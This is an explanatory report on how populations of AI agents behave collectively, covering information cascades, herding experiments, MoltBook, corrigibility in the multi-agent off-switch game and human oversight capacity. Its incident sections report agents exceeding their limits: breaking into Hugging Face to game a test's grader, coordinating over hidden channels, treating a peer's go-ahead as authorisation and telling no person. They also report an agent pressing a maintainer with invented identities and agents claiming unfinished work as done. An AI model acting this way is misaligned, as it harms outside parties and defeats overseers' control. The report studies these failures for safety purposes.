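| Agents | Average contribution before | Average contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversations | $72.50 | $34.00 |
| First set from the social group | $100.00 | $79.75 |
| Second set from the social group | $100.00 | $86.75 |

Among the agents with no earlier conversations, those that played against a partner who had met the malicious player cut their contributions from $80 to $27. In the social group, this second-hand exposure had no effect.

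The experiment doesn't show agents regulating a bad member, because none of them warned, punished or excluded the malicious player. The social agents kept giving after it had exploited them, which is useful among honest partners but also lets a cheat keep taking advantage. Their trust may not have come from relationships, since two agents that had never met contributed more ($97 on average) than two that had talked often ($87.80). The comparison agents had talked to nobody, so a long friendly chat on any subject might have had the same effect. All the social players came from one group of ten, so repeating the game 20 times could not show whether another group would have behaved the same way.

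Lai and colleagues called their experiments exploratory and listed ways such a group could go wrong. Toxic agents might become central or form a majority, a trusted member's betrayal might do more harm than a stranger's, and closely connected agents might reinforce each other's false beliefs.

### How a cascade starts

A population can settle on a wrong choice even if every member is honest and reasons perfectly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a simple model in which agents choose one after another. Each sees what the earlier agents chose, but not the evidence they had.

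Suppose agents decide in turn whether to install a software package that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each agent runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. An agent that considers both possibilities equally likely tosses a coin. In this example, the package is unsafe, but the first two tests are wrong.

| Agent | Own test result | Earlier choices it sees | Chance that the package is safe, given what it knows | Choice |
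|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | none | 70% | install |
| 2 | safe | 1 install | 84% | install |
| 3 | unsafe | 2 installs | 57% | install |
| 4 | unsafe | 3 installs | 57% | install |
| 5 | unsafe | 4 installs | 57% | install |

Agent 3 is the first to go against its own test. It knows that agent 1 must have seen "safe". Agent 2 would have installed after a "safe" result, and half the time after an "unsafe" one, because that result would have cancelled out agent 1's and left the decision to a coin. Two installs in a row therefore have a probability of 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 if the package is safe and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 if it isn't. Adding its own "unsafe" result, agent 3 calculates

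$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{0.595 \times 0.3}{0.595 \times 0.3 + 0.195 \times 0.7} \approx 0.57$$

and installs. It would have installed after a "safe" result too, so its choice tells agent 4 nothing. Agent 4 is in exactly the same position as agent 3 was, and so is the thousandth agent. If the first five agents had pooled their test results, three against two, they would have put the chance that the package is safe at only 30%.

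With tests this accurate, about a quarter of populations end up in a wrong cascade and the rest in a right one. A very long line of agents is therefore right about 75% of the time, hardly better than a single agent at 70%. Because the agents see each other's choices, the population loses nearly all the accuracy that independent voters would gain under Condorcet's theorem.

But cascades are also fragile, because the agents following one are nearly indifferent between the options. If agent 3 had published its test result along with its choice, agent 4, whose own test also came back "unsafe", would have put the chance of safety at 36% and refused to install. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when agents can see all their predecessors' evidence, they eventually settle on the right choice. In theory, then, a population can recover from a bad start if new evidence keeps reaching later agents.

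### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment on how people's choices build on each other. They divided participants among nine separate online markets offering the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In one market, nobody could see what others had downloaded, so download counts measured each song's own appeal. In the other eight, participants saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. A second experiment also listed the songs in order of downloads. Success was more unequal in the markets with visible counts, and harder to predict because different songs became hits in different markets.

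*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 168,480 agents on 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the very small Gemma 3 4B. It used 48 newly generated songs, so no model could have learned during training which ones were popular. Each agent received an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. The agents heard no music and could not talk to each other.

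All the agents in a world ran on the same model. For each model, one world of 1,440 agents chose independently. Eight worlds of 720 agents saw running counts of recommendations next to titles in random order, which the researchers call weak influence. Another eight saw the counts next to titles sorted by count, which they call strong influence.

To measure self-correction, the researchers split each run into two halves and calculated

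$$\Delta\rho = \rho_2 - \rho_1$$

where $\rho_1$ is the correlation between the songs' ranking by recommendations in the first half and their ranking in the independent world, and $\rho_2$ is the same correlation for the second half alone. A positive difference means that later choices moved closer to what the agents would have chosen on their own.

People corrected themselves in 15 of the 16 original worlds with visible counts. Their correlation with independent taste rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Some of the language models' worlds moved closer to independent taste and others moved further away, with changes averaging close to zero under strong influence.

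The first few agents largely decided what became popular. The table compares two ways of predicting popularity under strong influence.

| Population | Correlation with appeal in the independent world | Correlation between the first 30 choosers and everyone after them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.149 | 0.986 |
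| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the other 690 agents reproduced the first 30 agents' ranking almost exactly. Under weak influence, people relied much less on the early choices. Later choices had a correlation of only 0.316 with the early ones, compared with 0.740 with the songs' own appeal. But for 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices still predicted later choices better than the songs' appeal did, even under weak influence.

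When the average change is near zero, the amount there was to correct can still vary widely. GPT-5's choices stayed fairly close to its independent taste throughout, so there was less to correct than in the Gemma worlds, where there was a great deal. Models that scored higher on a broad index of ability generally strayed less from their independent choices. Reasoning models also strayed less, about a third as much as other models under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less easily influenced on simple tasks like this one, but they found that resisting influence did not guarantee self-correction.

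They also point out that the runs were finite, so the models might still correct themselves over longer sequences. The comparison with people is only rough, because people listened to real songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded them instead of recommending them. It also probably makes the models look better than they should, because people tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, and most models hardly did this. Some of what looks like herding among people under strong influence may therefore come from a habit of reading from the top.

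There is no right answer to which song is best, so these worlds departed from the agents' own taste rather than from the truth. The agents also saw only counts, much like the agents deciding on the software package. Agents that rejected a popular song could not tell later agents why, so the experiment doesn't show whether such explanations would have helped the later agents recover.

### Watching two million agents

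Researchers have also studied existing populations of agents, the largest of which is on MoltBook, a forum modelled on Reddit that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026 and Meta bought in March. People can read it, but only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free harness that lets them check the site about every half hour.

Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, a small fraction of those registered. As on human forums, a few agents and posts accounted for a large share of the activity, and interest in a post faded with time. However, upvotes rose less than proportionally with the size of a discussion, unlike on human forums.

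Records like these show how much agents interact and which ones get attention, but they are poor evidence about why. A post with 400 comments may get another 100 because it is interesting or because it already has 400. Music Lab could separate these explanations by offering the same songs to several separate groups of listeners, but MoltBook has only one history. The records also can't show what an agent would have written if it had not read the others' posts, and most posts contain no claim that a researcher could check.

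It is also unclear whose behaviour the records describe. In its first weeks, MoltBook had no way to check that a poster was an agent, and a journalist posted there directly. Journalists also traced many of the posts that made the site famous to instructions from people. An exposed database showed that 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, an average of nearly 90 each, so accounts that seemed to agree with each other may often have had the same owner.

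### Planting questions on MoltBook

For the *Superminds Test*, Li and colleagues planted "probing agents" on MoltBook that looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers, so the researchers could mark the replies. The probing agents did not steer the discussion after posting. The researchers used three kinds of task, each testing an ability that the harder ones depend on.

The hardest of the three tasks used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam to test whether agents could reason together. In the second, a probing agent posted a school arithmetic problem and others added the necessary facts in separate comments, so an agent had to combine them. For instance, the post might ask for a basketball player's total score over four years, while two comments gave the games per year and the points per game. In the easiest task, a post gave a number and a rule, such as counting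 up in twos, and the next agent only had to continue the count.

| Task | Posts | Posts with a reply from an ordinary agent | Quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 35 (1.6%) | at least one right answer on 4 questions |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 10 (9.7%) | 11 of 17 comments solved the problem |
| Counting | 50 | 15 (30%) | 6 of 17 comments continued correctly |

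On the full set of exam questions, MoltBook scored 0.19% if one right comment was enough, and 0.14% if the discussion as a whole had to reach the right answer. Working alone, GPT-5.2 scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7%. Nearly all of this gap arose because most questions on MoltBook received no replies. Of the 35 questions that did, four had at least one right comment, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three. GPT-5.2 answered five of the same 35 correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. These numbers are too small to show that the agents on MoltBook reason worse than the models alone.

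However, a judge model rated 76.5% of the comments on the exam questions as superficial or irrelevant, and only 9% contained any substantial reasoning. When the researchers removed the comments that gave explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models as hints, three models did better on the 35 questions, five did worse and one did the same.

The agents appeared more capable in the arithmetic task. Of the 12 comments that attempted a solution, 11 were correct, so the agents could combine facts from several comments when they tried. But most agents never tried, and more than 90% of the arithmetic posts got no answer. Mistakes in those posts would go uncorrected even if the few agents who commented elsewhere were very good at the task.

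The probing posts may have been unusually dull. Many people on a human forum would also scroll past an exam question, and Li and colleagues did not post the same tasks on one to compare. But discussions under other MoltBook posts also typically went only one reply deep, and even the most popular posts averaged a depth of at most 1.5. A discussion has to go at least two replies deep for a critic to object and the author to respond. Popular posts attracted more agents, but these mostly left one comment each and did not reply to one another.

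This can be true even though Garcia's totals come to almost five comments per post, because the average is a poor guide to a typical post when a few posts attract most of the attention. A false claim might get many replies on a famous thread and none elsewhere.

None of the three tasks included a mistake for the agents to find, so the test measured prerequisites for correction, not correction itself. A direct test would plant false claims in popular and obscure discussions, then count how many false claims and how many true claims the agents challenged.

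### When a few agents do most of the work

Activity also becomes concentrated when every agent has a reason to take part. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents that worked on shared coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. They call these groups societies, but the groups are closer to very large teams, since the agents have a common task and send messages over a fixed network. All the agents in a group had the same model, prompt and tools, so none started with an advantage.

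The researchers recorded 1.5 million steps in which an agent delegated part of a task, revised a claim, contradicted one or merged several into one. They linked each step to the claim it built on, which let them trace all the work that followed from a single starting claim. The amount of work varied enormously. Most claims led to little, while the largest led to 1,320 further steps. Over a wide range, the probability that a claim led to $x$ steps followed

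$$P(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}\, e^{-x/x_c}$$

with $\alpha$ about 2.2. In the range where the first factor dominates, twice as much follow-up work is therefore about 4.6 times as rare. The second factor makes the very largest cases rarer still, because agents run out of context, tokens and time. Researchers call this a truncated power law.

To see how unequally agents contributed, Venkatesh and Cui calculated the share of the work done by the most active ones:

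$$S_k = \frac{\text{claims made by the } k \text{ most active agents}}{\text{claims made by all agents}}$$

In the largest groups, the most active tenth of the agents that contributed anything did about 34% of the work. Contributions were more unequal in larger groups.

The researchers explain it by the way agents choose what to work on. In their model, an agent picks claim $i$ with probability

$$\frac{x_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j x_j^{\beta}}$$

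where $x_i$ is the number of steps that have already built on the claim. If one claim has eight such steps and another has two, then with $\beta = 1$ the next agent picks the first claim 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0$ it would pick either equally often. The measured values of $\beta$ were positive, so claims that attracted early attention kept attracting more, as the early hits did in Music Lab. Agents that had contributed to these claims became the busiest.

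It is less clear whether this concentration harms accuracy. Groups succeeded most often at a moderate level of activity, and 68% of the runs with the highest level failed. Among those very active runs, the failures had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successes. Larger groups also had more trouble combining their work. Small groups with little follow-up work made about 21 merges for every 100 steps that expanded the discussion, compared with seven in the most heavily worked claims of 512-agent groups.

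A large group can therefore produce plenty of objections and still fail to settle them. But the researchers did not assign levels of activity at random, so the arguments may not have caused the failures. A hard problem could lead to more of both. It is also unclear whether the busiest agents caused failures, since their work included the merges that were more common in successful runs.

An intervention by Venkatesh and Cui provides better evidence. They added a rule that when merging fell too far behind on a claim, agents had to combine its existing branches before starting new ones. Success rates rose by 2% to 12% relative to the same groups without the rule, in every combination of task and network they tested. The gains were largest for planning tasks in densely connected groups, where merging had lagged the most. The rule also reduced the busiest agents' share of the work, so the gains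 may have come from merging, from spreading the work more evenly, or from both.

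## Does a group of well-behaved agents behave well?

Developers mostly test the safety of agents one at a time, checking whether an agent refuses harmful requests, keeps to its permissions and lets people stop it. An operator who then runs a hundred copies has to assume the group will be as safe as the one agent that passed the tests. That assumption can be wrong even when every agent in the group would have behaved well alone.

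### When does a safety property carry over?

A safety property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Some properties compose trivially, such as never deleting a file, since a team can't delete one if none of its agents ever does. Spending limits do not. Suppose a council lets each of its agents spend up to £500 without asking. Ten agents can all respect the limit and together spend £5,000 on one project that nobody approved, and a monitor that watches one agent at a time will find nothing wrong.

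Anderson (2026) describes a real case of this kind in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, and other Claude agents carried them out. Earlier that year, Hammond and colleagues had warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

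Groups can also go wrong because agents act differently around others. An agent that would refuse a request alone may go along with it once others have. Software can enforce a common spending limit, but it's much harder to make an agent keep refusing after others have agreed.

### A consultancy that rarely refuses

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents were consultants writing a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, so the tasks offered a known and harmful way to please the client. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had increased its profits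 by discriminating between borrowers, which led to a $335 million settlement.

Each consultancy had managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other, and one specialist wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference. A model scored each proposal for business value and for "ethics", meaning how well it fitted principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. The experiment thus tests whether the behaviour Anthropic trained into a model persists in a group.

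The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The ethics scores for these tasks depended on how much misinformation the first program recommended and how many sepsis cases the second missed.

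The table gives the effect of using a team instead of a single agent, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

In all three settings, teams of Opus 4.1 agents did better business than single agents but scored lower on ethics. People confirmed the ethics difference for the consultancy. They rated 74 proposals without knowing who had written them, and gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The model's scores were 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap. The human raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics or law.

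Refusals explain part of the gap. A single agent that refuses produces no harmful proposal, but when an agent in a team refused, its colleagues stopped emailing it and passed their work to those still taking part. Suppose an agent refuses a request half the time, and a team of five goes ahead as long as one member is willing. If the agents decided independently, all five would refuse only $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of the time. Copies of one model probably refuse many of the same requests, so their similarity, which weakens a vote, should protect against part of this drop.

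But refusals account for only about 22% of the gap. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the original seven-point scale, and still scored 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded all refusals. Teams finished more proposals, and those proposals were also more harmful.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as financial projections or web searches, improved the proposal without considering the ethics. The concerned agents sent emails that the others ignored. An agent working alone saw the whole request and always discussed the ethics. This resembles the missing condition in the bus timetable, except that here nobody had written the condition down for the specialists.

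Shen and colleagues report that simple review steps did not close this gap. In one news run, an agent planned to evaluate the system in a way that favoured misinformation, and asked a colleague to approve the plan. The colleague had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. The researchers suspect that having a reviewer may make agents check their own work less, though their experiments don't isolate this effect.

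With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, but so did the teams' business advantage. On the news task, the newer model recommended less misinformation both alone and in teams, but the gap stayed the same size. Sonnet 4, another Claude model, had a large gap. The two GPT models had no general gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone and GPT-5 mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

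Groups therefore don't necessarily behave worse than their members, and better training can help. But Opus 4.1 did well on ethics when it worked alone, so a developer that tested only single agents would have missed the problem.

### One agent and its off switch

The consultants lost sight of part of the problem, but in theory a group can fail even when every agent considers all the consequences. The argument concerns corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction and shutdown, and begins with a single agent.

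In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the off-switch game. An agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. It wants what the person wants, but is unsure whether the action is good. Let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, which may be negative. Acting is worth $E[U]$ to the agent, the average value given what it believes. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a person who knows $U$ and never errs will allow the action when $U$ is positive and stop it when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth

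$$E[\max(U, 0)]$$

Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0. The same holds for the averages, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off.

For example, suppose an agent wants to merge library accounts that look like duplicates. It estimates a 70% chance that the merge is worth 10 and a 30% chance that the merge does damage and is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1. Waiting is worth 7, because the librarian would stop the merge in the bad case. The difference of 6 is the harm the agent expects the librarian to prevent. An agent that was certain the merge was good would gain nothing by waiting, so in this model the agent defers because of its doubt.

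Real people make mistakes, which reduces the value of waiting. A common way to model this is to say that the person allows an action of value $u$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more errors. With $\beta = 1$, the person allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out what this implies when the agent's beliefs about the value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent waits if

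$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

If $\mu$ is above this range, the agent trusts its own judgement more than the person's and acts. If $\mu$ is below it, the agent switches itself off.

### Two campaigns and one manager

Agrawal and colleagues then put two such agents in one firm. Each controls an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager's decision, or cancel it permanently. If only one campaign runs, the firm gets that campaign's value, $u_1$ or $u_2$. If both run, they split the budget and the firm gets $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$.

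Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign, with a mean of 0.48, and pessimistic about the other's, with a mean of −0.48. All standard deviations are 1, as is $\beta$. The table shows how much agent 1 and agent 2, in that order, expect the firm to gain.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
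| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

To test each agent's corrigibility on its own, the researchers assume that the other has scrapped its campaign. Both agents pass, since each then expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. But neither agent will scrap its campaign, because each expects more from launching than from scrapping, whatever the other does. Once agent 1 knows that agent 2 won't scrap its campaign, launching is its best choice. It expects −0.10 instead of −0.18 if agent 2 launches, and 0.41 instead of 0.39 if agent 2 waits. Agent 2 can work out that agent 1 will launch, so it does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03).

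Both agents therefore override the manager. This is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. By their own estimates, both would have done better if both had waited, with payoffs of 0.39 and 0.40 instead of −0.10 and 0.10.

Agent 1's worry is that the manager might run only the other campaign, which it believes to be a bad one. Launching its own rules that out. The condition for a single agent shows why its doubts no longer hold it back. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's own launch changes the firm's result by

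$$(0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$$

Agent 1 expects this change to be worth 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. It would wait only if the mean were at most half the variance, or 0.16, so it does not wait. Alone, it had a mean of 0.48 and a limit of 0.5, so it would have waited. Sharing the budget reduces its uncertainty far more than its expected gain.

The example depends on several assumptions:

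- The manager makes many mistakes. If the manager never did, waiting would always be at least as good as the alternatives, since it would only add options for someone who chooses the best one.
- The agents disagree about the campaigns, and each knows what the other believes.
- They choose at the same moment and cannot talk to each other.
- They are able to override the manager. Software that blocked a launch without approval would remove the problem.

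How the two actions combine also matters. If the firm's total were simply $u_1 + u_2$, whatever agent 2 did would add the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so agent 1 would choose as it does alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility then carries over to groups of any size. A small departure from this sum can break the result. Suppose an agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.4, and running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15. If the other agent launches, the first expects to add 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5, so it launches too.

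The margins in the advertising example are tiny, but the researchers report the same failure with many other ways of combining values. Language models don't calculate like this, so the theory can't predict how often real teams will override people. But it does show that a group of agents won't necessarily defer just because each agent defers when alone.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them later took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files for *Brief independent investigation of agents’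 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the prescribed way, and these agents began looking for ways to cheat. The messages let them share discoveries, divide up work and pick up where others had stopped. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was graded, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

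OpenAI had left out several safeguards it uses in its products, including filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that read a model's reasoning. In a later evaluation, ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. The incident is therefore good evidence that large groups of agents can carry out such an intrusion, but weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do so.

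The agents constantly corrected each other on technical matters. They repeated each other's experiments, refuted one agent's forecast of when their machines would restart, and apologised for false alarms. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. All this made them better at something they were not supposed to be doing, because mutual correction brings a group closer to the goal its members are pursuing, whether or not anyone approved that goal.

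It also missed the group's biggest mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a grader would check how they had found the answers, so they spent days trying to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they could have passed by just submitting their answers.

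### Who objected, and to whom

Many agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted that the action was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it thought the next step would do unauthorised harm. A peer then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the peer had no more right to authorise the step than the agent itself did.

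Agents could also restrain each other. One agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access and asked the others to consent or object. Another replied that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected used the same name as the one that had found the login credentials for Hugging Face, so it evidently had scruples about some actions but not others. According to OpenAI's report, some agents refused to join in at all, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. This goes further than Anderson, who wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group.

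No agent is known to have told a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another wondered whether it could notify anyone and concluded that there was "No user". Some raised the matter with other agents on the message board instead. None looked for a way to reach a person, although agents in the group had found several unauthorised ways to reach each other.

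It is less clear how much the group changed its members. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the intrusion during the busiest hour, an automated analysis found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it. Only 21 expressed a wish to help their peers, and 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several motives. Anderson points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already exploring ways to cheat, and that those who found it may have been readier than others to accept an excuse. A fair test would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the messages.

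Some agents acted against their own interest to help the group. Several ran experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help the others. Coordinators recruited agents that had little time left and sometimes pressed them to keep their promise. Developers usually want agents to cooperate, and OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

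The investigation relied heavily on agents checking agents. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were too long to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the intrusion, to search and summarise them. The researchers checked samples by hand and caught several errors, including summaries that adopted the intruders' point of view. They could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading, though they saw no sign of this.

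### A maintainer says no

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

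In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's human maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The agents were supposed to work independently. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. Nothing in AISI's summary indicates that an agent objected to what it found, but the summary doesn't describe the agents' reasoning in detail, so this is weaker evidence than the search of the OpenAI transcripts.

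The conditions were unusual here too. AISI had given the agents internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed its limits to solve the challenge. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still exceeded them. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It planned a further review with METR.

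### Six agents and twenty researchers

Harm can also begin with people who talk to the agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email accounts, a chat service, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, all with the OpenClaw harness. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used them and tried to make them misbehave.

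In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a password secret, then to delete the email that contained the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, and did so after asking the researcher to confirm. It lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone. Being discreet, helpful and careful to ask first would count as good behaviour towards its owner, but the agent should have asked its owner to confirm the reset.

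The study also reports that unsafe practices passed from one agent to another, that agents spread libellous claims among themselves, and that they sometimes reported finishing a task when they had not. It was observational, with no comparison group and no measure of how often these failures happen. The researchers wanted to establish that the failures exist, and one clear example is enough for that. Their setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to share an agent among several people in this way. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the study is better evidence about agents that obey strangers than about agents left to themselves.

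### How easily does bad behaviour spread?

A simple calculation shows why the rate of spread matters so much. Suppose each agent that picks up a harmful habit passes it on to $R$ others on average. If $R$ is below 1, a single case leads on average to a total of

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

cases. With $R = 0.8$, that is five agents. A safeguard that halves $R$ reduces the total to fewer than two. If $R$ is 3, however, halving it leaves 1.5, and the habit can still spread through a large population. The same safeguard can therefore be ample in one group and inadequate in another.

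Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how harmful ideas and behaviour spread between agents and, according to Anderson, found the risk easy to reduce at present, which is a reason not to treat spread as inevitable. Anderson suspects the result may partly reflect how hard it is to imitate realistic spread, since researchers have to guess which ideas would catch on among real agents. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) examined how one agent influences another through associations that a reader would not notice in the text. Anderson expects this kind of influence to be much harder to filter or monitor.

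The Hugging Face intrusion grew quickly, but not necessarily by persuasion. The share of agents on the message board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them reported a way in. These agents had similar tasks, had run into similar obstacles and mostly ran on the same model, so an opportunity that one found useful would probably be useful to most of the others. They may therefore have been inclined to act alike before anyone sent a message, and learned from it only that the opportunity existed. In that case, teaching agents to resist peer pressure would help less than stopping them from sharing such discoveries.

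Anderson also argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a large goal needs more help and so has more reason to recruit. The case he draws on supports only half of this, since the agents did look for help when they got stuck, but their goal throughout was to pass a test.

OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Distrust has drawbacks too, as the trust dilemma in hidden-profile tasks shows, and agents given conflicting goals in experiments have sabotaged each other. Anderson adds that agents trained to resist manipulation by their peers may become more attached to their current goal, and so less willing to let people correct them.

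## Where should people stay in the loop?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face constantly checked each other's work, but investigators found none that had asked a person whether to do that work at all. An operator who wants people to make such decisions can't send them everything, because a few hundred agents produce far more than any staff can read. The operator has to choose which decisions to show people, and whether to do so before or after those decisions take effect.

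### What a person adds

Agents can vote on which answer is right, but they can't determine what their principal wants that way. When Anthropic's agents held a contest over programming languages, the results could show which version of the program ran fastest, but only the users or their manager had the authority to make speed the deciding factor.

People also make different mistakes from models, and Kohli's estimates suggest that people share fewer mistakes with each other than models do. A reviewer who reads the agents' conclusion first may lose some of this advantage by relying on that conclusion. For example, an official who estimates the number of bus passengers before opening the agents' report checks it more independently than one who only looks for faults in it.

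A person can also take responsibility. A council can ask an official to explain an approval, and can discipline one who was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software that records every approval against a named person, then carries out only the approved action. This makes careless approvals traceable, though by the paper's own account it can't improve anyone's judgement. When many agents have contributed to a harm, it may be impossible to find the one at fault. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests learning from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole.

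### When approval becomes a habit

AI agents make some decisions too quickly for people to review. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that markets of AI agents need safeguards in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

Even slower decisions can be too numerous for people to review well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that asks a person for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through. The reviewer with five requests reads each one carefully, so the safeguard that asks less often gives better protection. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that an organisation should limit how much material enters review, because review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds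 what reviewers can handle.

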